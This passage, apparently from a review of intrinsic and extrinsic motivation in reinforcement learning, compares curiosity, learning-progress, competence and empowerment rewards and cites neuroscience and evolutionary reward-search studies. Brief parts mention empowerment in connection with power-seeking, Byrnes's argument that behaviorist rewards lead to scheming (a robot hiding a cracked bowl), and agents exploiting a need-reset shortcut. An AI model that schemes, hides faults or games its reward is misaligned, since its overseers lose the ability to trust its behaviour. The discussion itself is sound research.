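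The total is also limited in a closed world. Suppose the robot knows that its kitchen is one of 1,024 equally likely kitchens. It lacks 10 bits of information about which one it is in, so if it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits in total.

Practical versions do not always have these properties. Exact information gain takes too much computation for an agent that learns from images, so Mantiuk and colleagues used a substitute that compares the agent's estimate of its current state before and after it sees the new image. With the random light, the agent goes from 50 percent to certainty at every step, so the reward stays at 1 bit per step forever. The substitute is therefore as vulnerable to the noisy television as prediction error is, although exact information gain should not be.

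Learning progress is the rate at which errors are falling. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early form of it in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and a colleague developed it for robots in 2007. In its simplest form,

$$r_t = \bar{e}_{t-w} - \bar{e}_t$$

where $\bar{e}_t$ is the average error over the last $w$ attempts and $\bar{e}_{t-w}$ is the average over the $w$ attempts before those. The robot earns nothing from a light switch it has mastered, since its error was 0 and still is. It earns nothing from the static, where the error was 0.25 and still is. A wobbly bowl whose average error has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 earns 0.2. The robot therefore spends its time on things of intermediate difficulty and leaves them when it has mastered them or stopped improving.

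The rewards from one object, summed over successive blocks of attempts, equal the average error in the first block minus the average error in the last. This total has the same difference form as homeostatic reward, so no single object can supply reward endlessly unless it keeps changing.

Learning progress has to be estimated, and the average error on static rises and falls slightly by chance. These changes cancel out if the designer counts both increases and decreases, but if only improvements count, static gives reward again. Learning progress can also be slow to appear. A robot may need a hundred failed attempts to open a jar before it improves at all, and during those attempts the measure can't distinguish the jar from static.

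### Competence and self-set goals

Rewards for competence depend on what the agent can do, rather than on how well it predicts. For example, a robot can learn to predict exactly how an egg breaks without getting any better at carrying eggs.

Psychologists do not define competence very precisely. Self-determination theory, which Deci and Ryan developed, treats it as a basic psychological need, but this kind of need has no set point. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, start from an earlier finding that writers on the theory use the word for four different things: having an effect, using a skill, doing well at a task, and getting better. They match each with reward functions from machine learning, which is useful here because the four kinds of reward run out in different ways.

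For having an effect, they choose a method called RIDE. It rewards the change between two successive observations, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new state:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

The function $\phi$ is a learned description that leaves out what the agent cannot affect. A robot that knocks over a stack of pans earns a large reward the first time and less each time after, even if the crash is just as loud. Without the division, it could earn the same reward every time. Lintunen and colleagues note that the declining reward fits White's original idea, which required the effect to be novel, although recent versions of self-determination theory have dropped that requirement.

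DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", rewards an agent for using its skills in distinguishable ways. The agent has a fixed number of skills, which have no set behavior at first. It picks one at random at the start of each episode, and a separate network predicts from the agent's state which skill is running. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct skill. With eight skills, the reward is −3 bits when the network gives each skill the same probability, and 0 when it gives the correct one a probability of 1. The robot might learn to circle the table under one skill and wait by the fridge under another. Once all eight are easy to tell apart, the reward stops increasing.

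For doing well at a task, the agent can set its own goals. A method called RIG turns images into points in an abstract space, picks a point $g$ as the goal, and gives as reward the negative distance between the goal and the current state:

$$r_t = -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

The full version also weights some dimensions of the space more heavily than others. If the goal is an image of the bowl on the shelf, the reward reaches its maximum of zero when the bowl is there. Each individual goal can therefore be satiated, much as a need can, and any open-endedness must come from the process that picks the next goal.

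Getting better can steer this choice. The system CURIOUS, by Colas and colleagues, keeps track of how often the agent succeeds at each kind of goal, and favours those where the success rate $C$ is changing. The competence progress on goal $g$ is

$$CP_t(g) = \left| C_t(g) - C_{t-w}(g) \right|$$

If the robot now stacks plates successfully 50 percent of the time, up from 20, its progress is 0.3. Opening the fridge (always successful) and juggling eggs (never successful) both get 0. Because progress is the absolute value of the change, the robot also returns to a skill it is starting to lose. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to practise, but it would be a bad reward, because the robot could let its plate-stacking lapse and then relearn it, and be rewarded for both the decline and the recovery.

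### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has, whatever it uses the control for. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later observes:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\omega(a \mid s)} I(S'; A \mid s) = \max_{\omega(a \mid s)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) defines the mutual information between two things as the drop in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other. The first term is large when many outcomes are possible, and the second is small when each action has a reliable result. The maximum is over $\omega$, the possible ways of choosing actions, so empowerment describes what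 the agent could do rather than what it does.

Suppose the robot can roll one step north, south, east or west. In the middle of the floor, each move leads somewhere different, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. On a wet floor where it slides in a random direction whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. Static also gives zero empowerment, and so does the remote control if each button brings up random static. A remote with eight buttons that each reliably bring up a different channel gives 3 bits.

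The empowerment reward does not depend on how often the robot has done something before. A robot in the middle of the floor gets 2 bits per step on its first day and the same years later, when it has learned everything about the floor. One step can give at most the logarithm of the number of actions, but this limit rises if the designer counts outcomes several steps ahead. Two moves can end in nine places, which gives 3.2 bits, and ten moves on a large enough floor can end in 121 places, which gives 6.9. Keys, tools and open doors raise the reward further, which is why empowerment comes up in discussions of power-seeking.

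An agent has to know what its actions do before it can work out its empowerment. Most agents start without this knowledge, and a reward for control gives them only an indirect reason to acquire it.

### How the rewards compare in experiments

Mantiuk and colleagues tested novelty, information gain and empowerment in a small grid world with lava that killed the agent, ice that made it slide unpredictably, and walls that blocked its way. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid.

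The first agent received a ready-made description of its position and had 10,000 steps in each of five runs per reward. With information gain alone, it discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to learn to predict the ice and slid into the lava. With empowerment alone, it stayed where it started and never died. With the two rewards added together, it explored most of the grid and began to avoid the ice once it learned that it had no control there, which gave it more discoveries per death.

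The second agent, based on DreamerV3, had to learn from images in a million steps. Combining the rewards gave it a smaller advantage. With empowerment alone, it explored its starting room but never got through the gap.

The researchers also trained this second agent without task reward in four simpler worlds, then measured how well it reached a goal in new layouts. Novelty and information gain worked better in predictable worlds, and empowerment worked better in random ones. In one world the walls moved at random, and the agent with information gain kept watching them and rarely reached the goal during training, an example of the noisy television problem. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part. Because these worlds were tiny, the results are fair evidence that the rewards produce different behaviour but weak evidence about which would suit a real kitchen.

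In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (October 2026), Kutscher, Keller and colleagues compared rewards to see which makes an agent behave most like an animal. They trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 rewards, including prediction error, random network distillation, learning progress, several forms of empowerment, and DIAYN. The fly chose one of seven movements every tenth of a second, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Each version trained for 50 million choices with no task reward. The researchers then put the simulated fly on a simulated ball, to match an experiment in which nine real flies walked on a ball in the dark while a microscope recorded their brain activity.

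In real flies, activity in one brain region 15 to 8 seconds before a turn predicted the turn's direction with 66.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The flies' movements in the same period predicted it with 60.5 percent accuracy. For DIAYN, the network's internal activity gave 82.1 percent and movements gave 74.7 percent. Both accuracies were higher than in the real flies, but the ratio of internal to movement accuracy was the same, about 1.1. Never Give Up, a curiosity method, came close to the real flies' internal accuracy with 65.4 percent, but its movements were slightly more predictive than its internal activity. Nine of the 20 methods produced simulated flies that never turned or turned only one way.

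DIAYN also matched the differences between individual flies, some of which mostly turn left and others mostly right. Its nine test runs used nine different skills, and the runs' turning preferences covered much of the flies' range. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given each fly one fairly fixed way of exploring so that the population covers more ground.

Part of this match may come from the design. DIAYN kept one skill for each 30-minute run, which makes turns easier to predict. The researchers reply that an untrained network and another skill-learning method on the same schedule showed a much narrower spread of turning preferences. This is a good reply about the spread but a weaker one about predictability. All 20 methods also shared the same training settings, which probably suited some better than others. Even a perfect match would not show whether flies find having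 distinct habits rewarding.

### Which rewards are open-ended?

So far "open-ended" has meant that no fixed final state satisfies the drive. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter definition for processes that produce things over time, such as observations, goals, skills or reward functions. An observer considers such a process open-ended if, for any moment $t$, there is a later moment at which the process produces something new to that observer.

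The process must therefore produce infinitely many different things, because however many it has produced, the definition guarantees at least one more. This rules out any process limited to a finite set of goals, such as an agent that switches forever among ten skills. For agents with goals, a learning problem is open-ended if its goals come from an open-ended process.

By this standard, none of the rewards above is open-ended by itself. Visit-count bonuses that shrink with repeated visits, information gain and learning progress all depend on a supply of new things, which is limited in a closed kitchen with a finite number of distinguishable states. Whether the robot keeps learning then depends as much on the owner bringing in new things as on the reward function. Empowerment fails because it can keep rewarding, forever, a robot that stands in the middle of the floor and never does anything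 new.

A robot rewarded for prediction error might watch a screen of static, which can show so many different pictures that the robot will in practice never see the same one twice. An observer who counts every picture as new would have to call this open-ended, although the robot is learning nothing. Sigaud and colleagues accept that novelty depends on the observer, and suggest that a demanding observer could require things to be "substantially new" or "interestingly new". This rules out the static, but much of the difficulty then lies in defining "interestingly".

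Self-set goals come closest to open-ended learning, because the method includes a process for producing goals. RIG picks its goals from a continuous space, so it has infinitely many to choose from. But Sigaud and colleagues class continuous goal spaces as trivial cases, along with counting to ever higher numbers. Their example is an agent that approaches its top speed by aiming for smaller and smaller increases. A robot that sets a bowl down 10 centimetres from the edge of the table, then 10.1, then 10.11, would meet the definition in the same trivial way. They therefore define a second-order problem, in which the agent also keeps producing new kinds of goal. The kitchen robot might go from bowl positions to table arrangements, then to recipes. They concede that the new kinds could also be trivial, and leave the conditions that would rule this out for later work.

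The strict definition also requires infinite time, which no robot has. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of goals might look open-ended in practice over a finite life. This looser sense is usually more relevant for a robot that will work for ten years.

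## Where the line between the two kinds could be drawn

Hunger and a reward for visiting new rooms seem to be clearly different kinds of motivation, but the difference is harder to define. Psychologists usually contrast intrinsic motivation, which is doing something for its own sake, with extrinsic motivation, which is doing it for a separate outcome. Researchers who use these terms draw the line in at least five ways: by where the reward signal originates, what it is for, what satisfies it, whether it depends on what the agent has learned, and whether separate machinery produces it.

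### Inside or outside the agent

The terms suggest that intrinsic rewards come from inside the agent and extrinsic ones from outside. Machine learning researchers often start from a similar distinction. Aubret and colleagues, for instance, call the score in a game an extrinsic reward because someone provides it "expertly and specifically for the task".

Hunger is an obvious hard case because it starts inside the body but seems to belong with task rewards more than with curiosity. Aubret and colleagues separate the source of a motivation from the reason for acting, and they class hunger as internal but extrinsic. In a similar example, they describe one child who does homework because she finds it interesting and another who does it because he thinks it will be crucial for getting a job. Nobody is forcing the second child, so his motivation is internal, but it is extrinsic because the outcome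 he wants lies outside the activity.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, rejects the criterion altogether. Both kinds of motivation respond to things outside the agent, such as a meal or an unfamiliar object, and both need a mechanism inside the agent to turn these things into reward. The criterion is also little help to the designer of the kitchen robot. The robot's battery, sorting and learning signals all come from outside in the sense that the designer wrote them, and from inside in the sense that the robot's computer calculates them.

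### Material resources or knowledge

Baldassarre prefers to classify motivations by their function. Extrinsic motivations lead animals to acquire material resources and robots to accomplish their users' goals. Intrinsic motivations "can drive the acquisition of knowledge and skills" when no extrinsic motivation is present. By this criterion, hunger is extrinsic because its function is to get food, regardless of where it originates.

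The two kinds also differ in timing, since an animal benefits from food as soon as it eats but from knowledge only when it later applies it. This delay makes it hard to measure how well an intrinsic motivation works. Baldassarre describes a competition that avoids this problem by dividing a simulated robot's life into two phases. In the first, the robot handles objects freely, with no goal or reward from the organisers. In the second, the organisers ask it to recreate particular arrangements of the objects, and its success shows how useful its earlier learning was.

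A motivation can serve several functions at once, which makes it difficult to draw the line by function. Baldassarre arranges functions in a hierarchy, with reproductive success at the top for animals and usefulness to the user at the top for robots. At the top level, eating and exploring have the same function, which is one reason Barto and colleagues see a continuum instead of a line. Eating and exploring differ only at a lower level, so whoever applies the criterion has to choose the level.

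You also can't tell a reward's function from its formula. The novelty reward that Burda and others used in *Montezuma's Revenge* helped their agent score points. Another designer could use the same reward to get a map of the game's rooms.

### What satisfies the signal

Baldassarre adds that the two kinds usually have different "time signatures". Extrinsic motivations "tend to go away when the related resources are acquired" and return when the resources run low, as hunger does a few hours after a meal. Motivations that track the agent's own knowledge "tend to go away for good" once the agent has learned something, such as how a magic trick works, unless it forgets.

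Baldassarre's account is compatible with the usual view that needs have an end and curiosity does not, though the two seem to conflict. In Baldassarre's account, both go away, but only curiosity goes away permanently, since hunger returns after each meal. That describes curiosity about a single trick, which ends once the trick is explained. The usual view describes a drive that rewards any new knowledge, so an agent that has learned how one trick works is still rewarded for learning about the next.

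A satiation criterion must therefore specify whether it applies to a single object of the motivation or to the whole reward signal. The kitchen robot's learning signal runs out for each bowl, but continues as long as new things keep arriving in the house. The battery signal returns whenever the battery drains, but at any moment a definite amount of charge would be enough to stop it.

### Whether the reward depends on learning

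Aubret and colleagues also offer a more formal criterion, which draws on work by Oudeyer and Kaplan. An extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function of the environment that "does not depend on previous experience of the agent". We can write such a reward as

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. An intrinsic reward has another input, $\theta_t$, which stands for what the agent has learned by step $t$:

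$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1};\, \theta_t)$$

One can test this by comparing two robots with the same battery level in the same kitchen, one new and one that has worked there for a year. Each pushes a bowl, which slides 13 centimetres. If the reward is the squared prediction error, the new robot, which predicted 10 centimetres, gets 9, and the experienced robot, which predicted 13, gets 0. If each robot then charges its battery from 4 tenths to 5 tenths, both get a reward of 7 under the squared drive.

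This test places hunger with task rewards only if the state includes the body. Aubret and colleagues include it, treating temperature, hunger and thirst as stimuli like any others. If the state covered only the kitchen, the robot's reward for charging would seem to change from one occasion to the next for no visible reason. But the state must also leave out what the robot has learned. Otherwise even curiosity becomes a fixed function of the state, and the test no longer separates the two kinds.

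Baldassarre explains that for a reward to depend on learning, the agent needs one component that learns, a second that measures how much the first has learned, and a third that uses this measurement to choose actions or to learn. In the kitchen robot, these could be a network that predicts how bowls move, a calculation of how quickly the network's errors are falling, and the policy. He calls motivations with this structure "epistemic". Visit counts and empowerment lack it, so he lists them as "other" intrinsic motivations. A visit count, for example, records how often the robot has been in the pantry, whether or not the robot remembers anything about the pantry.

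Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, draws a similar line for a different purpose. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it "depends only on externally-visible actions, behaviors, and/or the state of the world". Almost all reward functions in the literature are behaviorist, including game scores and the ratings that train chatbots. His example of an exception is a reward for curiosity or novelty. A reward based on prediction error fits this exception, because an observer would have to know what the robot expected, but one based on visit counts seems behaviorist, because anyone watching the robot could keep the count.

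Byrnes's exceptions also include much more than curiosity. He thinks the innate human drives behind morality, norm-following and self-image depend on what is going on in a person's mind as well as what the person does. Suppose two robots put a cracked bowl back in the cupboard, one because it didn't notice the crack and the other to hide it. A reward function with access to the robots' plans could penalize only the second. That penalty would have nothing to do with learning about the world. Byrnes's line therefore separates rewards by what the designer has to measure, rather than separating needs from open-ended drives.

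### Separate machinery

If different parts of the brain produced hunger and curiosity, that would be a reason to treat them as different kinds. *Seeking motivation and reward* (2022), a review, proposes something similar: a motivation system for acquiring information that has its own neural basis and involves the hippocampus, a region important for memory. But it defines reward broadly, as anything that prompts and reinforces approach, whether food or an unfamiliar object.

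Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, compared the two motives directly. Their participants, who had not eaten for at least two hours, watched videos of magic tricks and looked at pictures of food. They rated how curious they were about each trick or how much they wanted each food. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning a gamble, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and they chose whether to take it. A win improved their chances of learning the secret or getting the food after the experiment, and a loss increased the electric shock they could expect. The researchers demonstrated the shock beforehand and left the electrodes attached, but gave no shocks for losing.

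People took more risk for things they wanted more, and curiosity affected their choices much as hunger did. In the first experiment, with 32 people, a one-unit increase in the rating in the researchers' statistical model multiplied the odds of gambling by about 3.2 for tricks and 3.1 for food. A second experiment, with 29 people, tested whether curiosity made people overestimate their chances of winning. Their estimates followed the odds on the wheel and had no clear relation to their ratings.

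Another 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. Lau and colleagues found that when the trick, question or food first appeared, the nucleus accumbens was more active before gambles that people accepted than before gambles they declined. The nucleus accumbens is in the lower part of the striatum, which is closely involved in reward. At the moment of decision, the caudate nucleus (in the upper part of the striatum) and the dopamine regions of the midbrain were also more active for accepted gambles. Activity in these regions at that moment did not differ significantly between food and curiosity.

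The scanner experiments showed small differences between food and curiosity. Food ratings predicted gambling more strongly than curiosity ratings did, and a cluster of five measurement points in the left accumbens responded more strongly to food. Lau and colleagues suggest that the long preparation for the scan had made people hungrier. A further analysis linked the ratings to the decisions through activity in the accumbens and then the caudate, but this result is correlational and only just significant (p = 0.044).

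Lau and colleagues see their experiments as strong evidence for a common framework of reward learning. The experiments show that curiosity and hunger affect choices in similar ways, but they are weaker evidence that the same machinery produces both. Comparing accepted with declined gambles shows what happens in the brain when a person finds something worth a risk, and this could be much the same for any attractive thing. Each point in the scan was a cube 3 millimetres wide, so separate groups of neurons for food and for knowledge could lie side by side within it and look like one group.

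Activity in these regions is also hard to interpret. In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (2020), people who chose to look at images of death, violence or harm showed activity in the striatum too. According to the study, this is not enough to conclude that they found the choice rewarding, because these regions take part in many psychological processes. Lau and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own results.

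Recordings from individual neurons avoid the problem of resolution. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009, *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*) offered macaque monkeys varying amounts of water, and the monkeys sought advance information about how much they would get. The dopamine neurons that signalled the expected amount of water also responded to the prospect of information. A 2024 review, *To know or not to know?*, cites further work with the same result and reports that both monkeys and humans want information more when they are more uncertain. *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) points out that in many such experiments the information did not help the animals make decisions. They therefore seem to value it for itself.

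Another explanation for the monkeys' behaviour is that they may want the information only for the pleasure of looking forward to a large drink. *The value of what's to come* (2020) supports this with brain scans of people. Activity in the dopamine regions of the midbrain matched a model in which good news raises the expected pleasure of waiting as well as the expected reward. If this is also true of monkeys, the neurons that respond to information may be responding to water. The explanation fits magic tricks less well, because the secret of a trick doesn't predict any later reward.

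The evidence as a whole suggests that hunger and curiosity share the later stages of the process, where the brain compares options and learns from the results. There is much less evidence about the earlier stages, which probably differ. The hunger hormone ghrelin, for instance, has no obvious role in making a magic trick interesting. An artificial agent has the same arrangement if it computes a battery signal and a learning signal in separate modules and then adds them into one reward.

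### Curiosity in the cortex, hunger in the brainstem?

Byrnes and Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who studies the neocortex, disagree about where those earlier stages are. Both divide the brain into two parts. In Byrnes's version, a learning part makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex and the striatum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. A much smaller steering part, made up of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is largely specified by genes and sends the reward signals that train the learning part.

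Byrnes reads Hawkins as placing admirable motives, such as the wish to understand the universe, in the cortex, and hunger and sexual desire in older brain regions. Byrnes replies that every motive ultimately comes from the steering part. He thinks Hawkins's own theory implies this, because Hawkins describes the cortex as a model of the world without goals or values. Such a model could represent the universe in great detail without producing any motive to learn more about it.

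A reader of Byrnes objected that curiosity might come from how the cortex is organised, for example if reducing errors in the cortex's predictions is rewarding. Byrnes distinguishes learning from an error, which the cortex certainly does, from wanting to seek out or reduce errors, which requires a reward. He accepts that the brain uses signals from the cortex to calculate reward. He admits that assigning the circuit that connects these signals to reward to either the cortex or the brainstem is somewhat arbitrary, though he usually finds the brainstem more natural.

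This concession removes much of the disagreement about curiosity. A curiosity reward needs information about what the agent has learned and a rule that turns this information into reward. Byrnes may be right that the rules for curiosity and hunger sit side by side, while the information for curiosity comes from the cortex and that for hunger comes from the body. His claim about where the rules sit is a hypothesis, and the brain scans above don't test it.

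### Seven cases

The table applies the five criteria to seven cases, including the set of fruit images from the 2024 framework by Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues.

| Case | Where does it originate? | What is it for? | What satisfies it? | Does it depend on learning? | What produces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | The body | Food | A meal, for a few hours | No, if the state includes the body | Body sensors, then reward circuits shared with curiosity |
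| A user's task | The user | The user's goal | The finished task, if it has an end | No | Sensors that check the result |
| Money | Outside, through learned associations | Whatever it buys | No fixed amount | Yes, unless a designer rewards it directly | Learned estimates of value |
| Play | Inside | Mostly skills for later | Tiredness or boredom, for a while | Partly | Unclear |
| Curiosity about one question | Inside, often after an outside prompt | Knowledge | The answer, for good | Yes | Knowledge of what is missing, then reward circuits shared with hunger |
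| Empowerment | A calculation inside the agent | Skills, and control over things | Nothing | Only if the agent has to learn what its actions do | A model of what actions do |
| A set of fruit images | The designer | Knowledge | A complete set | No, if the reward only counts images | A counter |

Only the user's task counts as extrinsic under the first, second and fourth criteria. Under the third, its classification depends on whether the task has an end.

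The criterion about learning should apply only to primary rewards, which include both hunger and curiosity. Money is a secondary reward, which means it became rewarding through its association with other rewards. How rewarding it is depends on experience, since a banknote that would please an adult does nothing for a toddler. Without this restriction, the criterion would therefore group money with curiosity, a confusion Baldassarre warns against. If a designer directly rewards a trading program for its bank balance, however, money is a primary reward for that program and does not depend on what the program has learned.

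Play fits Baldassarre's function criterion better than his timing criterion. A child who has mastered a slide may go down it again the next day, so the wish to play can return, as hunger does. She may still be learning something, or she may just like the sensation. The word "play" probably covers several different rewards.

Baldassarre classes empowerment as an intrinsic motivation because it helps an agent acquire skills, but keys and tools, which are material resources, also raise it. The reward is also a fixed function of the state if the designer gives the robot a correct model of what its actions do. Empowerment would then belong with hunger under the test with the two robots.

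The criteria split most evenly on the fruit images. The images serve the robot's knowledge, so the motivation is intrinsic in Baldassarre's 2019 terms, but it counts as a need under the 2024 framework because the designer hardwired it. The reward stops when the set is complete, but it can return if someone deletes half the images, because the robot is then short of images just as it can be short of charge.

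### What matters to a designer

Training depends only on the numbers the reward function gives, so two reward functions that give the same number in every situation train an agent in the same way, even if one designer was thinking of resources and the other of knowledge. Origin and function therefore affect training only if they change the formula. Separate machinery also makes no difference to training if the designer adds the signals together before the agent learns from them, although separate modules may be easier to inspect.

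Satiation and dependence on learning both affect how much reward the agent gets. Satiation matters most for predicting how far the agent will go for a reward, because it determines whether the agent can always gain more. Dependence on learning matters more for building and testing the reward. The agent earns 9 for pushing a bowl one day and nothing for the same push a month later, so a designer can't check the reward function by listing situations and their rewards. The decline also depends on the prediction network continuing to learn. If an engineer freezes that network to save computing time, the agent keeps earning 9 for every push.

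Function is still a useful criterion when the designer evaluates the result. A battery signal should improve the robot's performance within hours, while a learning signal may not do so until the robot gets a new task, as in the two-phase competition.

A reward can satiate or be open-ended regardless of its function. Charging to 80 percent serves a material need and has an end, while sorting as much fruit as possible serves the user and has no end. Among rewards that serve knowledge, one for collecting 500 fruit images has an end, but one for any improvement in the robot's predictions has no end as long as the house keeps changing.

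A designer who confuses whether a reward is for learning with whether it has a limit can make two mistakes. They might limit the reward for learning but leave the reward for sorting unlimited because sorting is "only a task". They might also remove every reward for knowledge because they assume curiosity has no end, even though a reward for 500 images would have stopped at 500.

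## Whether one kind of motivation can be derived from the other

If a designer could derive curiosity from needs, the kitchen robot would not require a learning signal, because a robot rewarded only for a charged battery and sorted fruit would learn whatever helped it get them. If the designer could instead derive needs from curiosity, the battery signal would be unnecessary. Researchers have tried both, and some have tried to derive needs and curiosity from a single principle. Each attempt is in effect an argument that the two are not fundamentally different.

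### Evolution as a common source

Barto and colleagues rely on a formal framework for choosing reward functions when they place reward signals on a continuum. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe the framework in full in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

The framework separates fitness from reward. Fitness, $F(h)$, is a score for an agent's whole life history $h$, such as the number of offspring it had. The agent doesn't learn from this score. It learns from a reward function that it has from birth, and different reward functions lead agents to learn different things and so to live different lives. The best reward function gives the highest expected fitness over all the environments the agent might be born into:

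$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \mid r, E}\,[F(h)]$$

The inner average is over the lives that an agent with reward $r$ might lead in environment $E$, and the outer average is over the environments. One candidate in the search is the fitness-based reward, which gives the agent reward for each gain in fitness, for example 1 point per child, so the best reward function does at least as well as this one. If another function does better because it also rewards play, selection favours rewarding play for the same reason that it favours rewarding eating.

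Singh and colleagues used two simulations to test whether this happens. In the first, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. A box that the agent opened stayed half open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step, before the prey inside escaped. Open boxes closed with probability 0.1 per step, and closed boxes contained food again. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's position. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

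When food was always available, the best reward function gave 0.7 or 0.3 for a meal, depending on whether both boxes were open. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open, and small penalties at other times. When food was delayed, the best function gave no bonus for a half-open box, but reduced the penalty for being hungry from 0.05 to 0.01. Agents with this reward kept opening boxes during the 10,000 steps without food, so they knew where the boxes were when the food arrived.

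In both versions, these agents ate more over their lives than agents with the best fitness-based reward. They ran back and forth between the boxes, while the fitness-based agents mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

The second simulation had three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent could see the worm only when it reached the same square, and after each meal a new worm appeared in another corridor. The agent planned with a learned model that wrongly assumed its current observation contained everything relevant, so it took no account of which corridors it had just checked. Its reward had two parts:

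$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Before weighting, the second part gives 0.5 for an action last taken 2 steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago. The search gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the second part a weight of 0.989. The table shows average results over 200 environments.

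| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one moving at random, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, and the agent got stuck.

Singh and colleagues conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic motivation differ only in degree, because the same search produced rewards for both eating and exploring. Even sex only predicts reproductive success, so strictly speaking every built-in reward serves reproductive success somewhat indirectly.

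The simulations are good evidence that selection can favour rewards for behaviour with no immediate benefit. They are weaker evidence about where such rewards come from, because the researchers chose what the reward could depend on. The researchers included the time since an action was last taken because they expected it to produce useful exploration, and the search only set its weight.

The main objection is that a common origin does not make the learning signals alike. Eyes and livers both evolved because they helped animals to reproduce, but they differ in kind, not just in degree. Baldassarre (2011), in *What are intrinsic motivations?*, agrees that both kinds of motivation evolved because they increase fitness. But he argues that extrinsic motivations produce learning signals from the regulation of the body, while intrinsic ones produce them from events within the brain. Gershman (2025),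 in *Subjective functions*, adds that tracing all biological intelligence to natural selection is little help in finding the principles behind intelligent behaviour.

The corridor simulation supports this objection. Its best reward has one part that depends only on whether the agent has just eaten and another that depends on a record of its past actions. A designer would have to build, test and limit the two parts in different ways. Reward signals can differ only by degree in how directly they serve fitness and still differ sharply in whether they satiate or depend on learning.

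A common origin also doesn't guarantee that a drive will keep serving the purpose it was selected for. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for useful drives in small simulated worlds with keys and doors. Each candidate reward had four needs: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close something. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent was rewarded for reducing a weighted drive. The search set how much each event reduced its need and how fast the need grew back. In the reward that one search method selected, only the need for new views grew back. The agent therefore earned reward the first time it picked something up, dropped something, and opened or closed something in each episode, but could keep earning it for new views.

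This reward also helped on a task that the search had not used. Averaged over training, agents succeeded in 46 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for a novelty bonus and less than 1 percent for task reward alone. A hand-designed reward that specified which key and door mattered reached 77 percent. Metoyer then returned to one of the original tasks and added an action that set every need to zero without penalty. The average success rate fell from 83 percent to 14 percent, below the 29 percent that agents achieved without any drives. The search environments contained no such action, so the search could not favour drives that were robust to it. These results come from a single-author preprint that tested only one new task.

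*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that exhaustive search works only for small sets of reward functions, and instead adjusts the reward gradually during training. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extends the problem to agents that may meet many tasks in a lifetime, and lets the reward depend on the agent's entire history so far. The search can then find rewards that change as the agent gains experience, as curiosity does.

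Singh and colleagues also explain that a reward other than fitness should help because it compensates for the agent's limitations, such as a short life in the box world and a bad model in the corridors. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis make this the general case for giving an agent goals that differ from its designer's. Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who hold that an agent that fully understood the world would do best if it cared only about the number of its descendants, but that caring about eating and sex helps real agents because they lack this understanding.

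### Exploration as a means

The economists' argument suggests that curiosity makes up for a lack of understanding. A second argument against a basic split builds on this idea by treating exploration as what a good planner does when it is uncertain. It assumes that the agent ultimately wants only task reward, or only to meet its needs, and that it assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be. The agent's actions change what it knows, which affects how well it can choose later. An agent that plans for the highest total reward will therefore explore whenever it expects better later choices to gain more reward than exploring loses, even if it gets no reward for knowledge itself.

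A Bayes-adaptive decision problem makes this exact by including the agent's beliefs in the state. Suppose the kitchen robot has a container route that gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and has just found a new route. The new route gives either 1 at every step or 0 at every step. The robot assigns each possibility a probability of one half, and one trial would show which is true.

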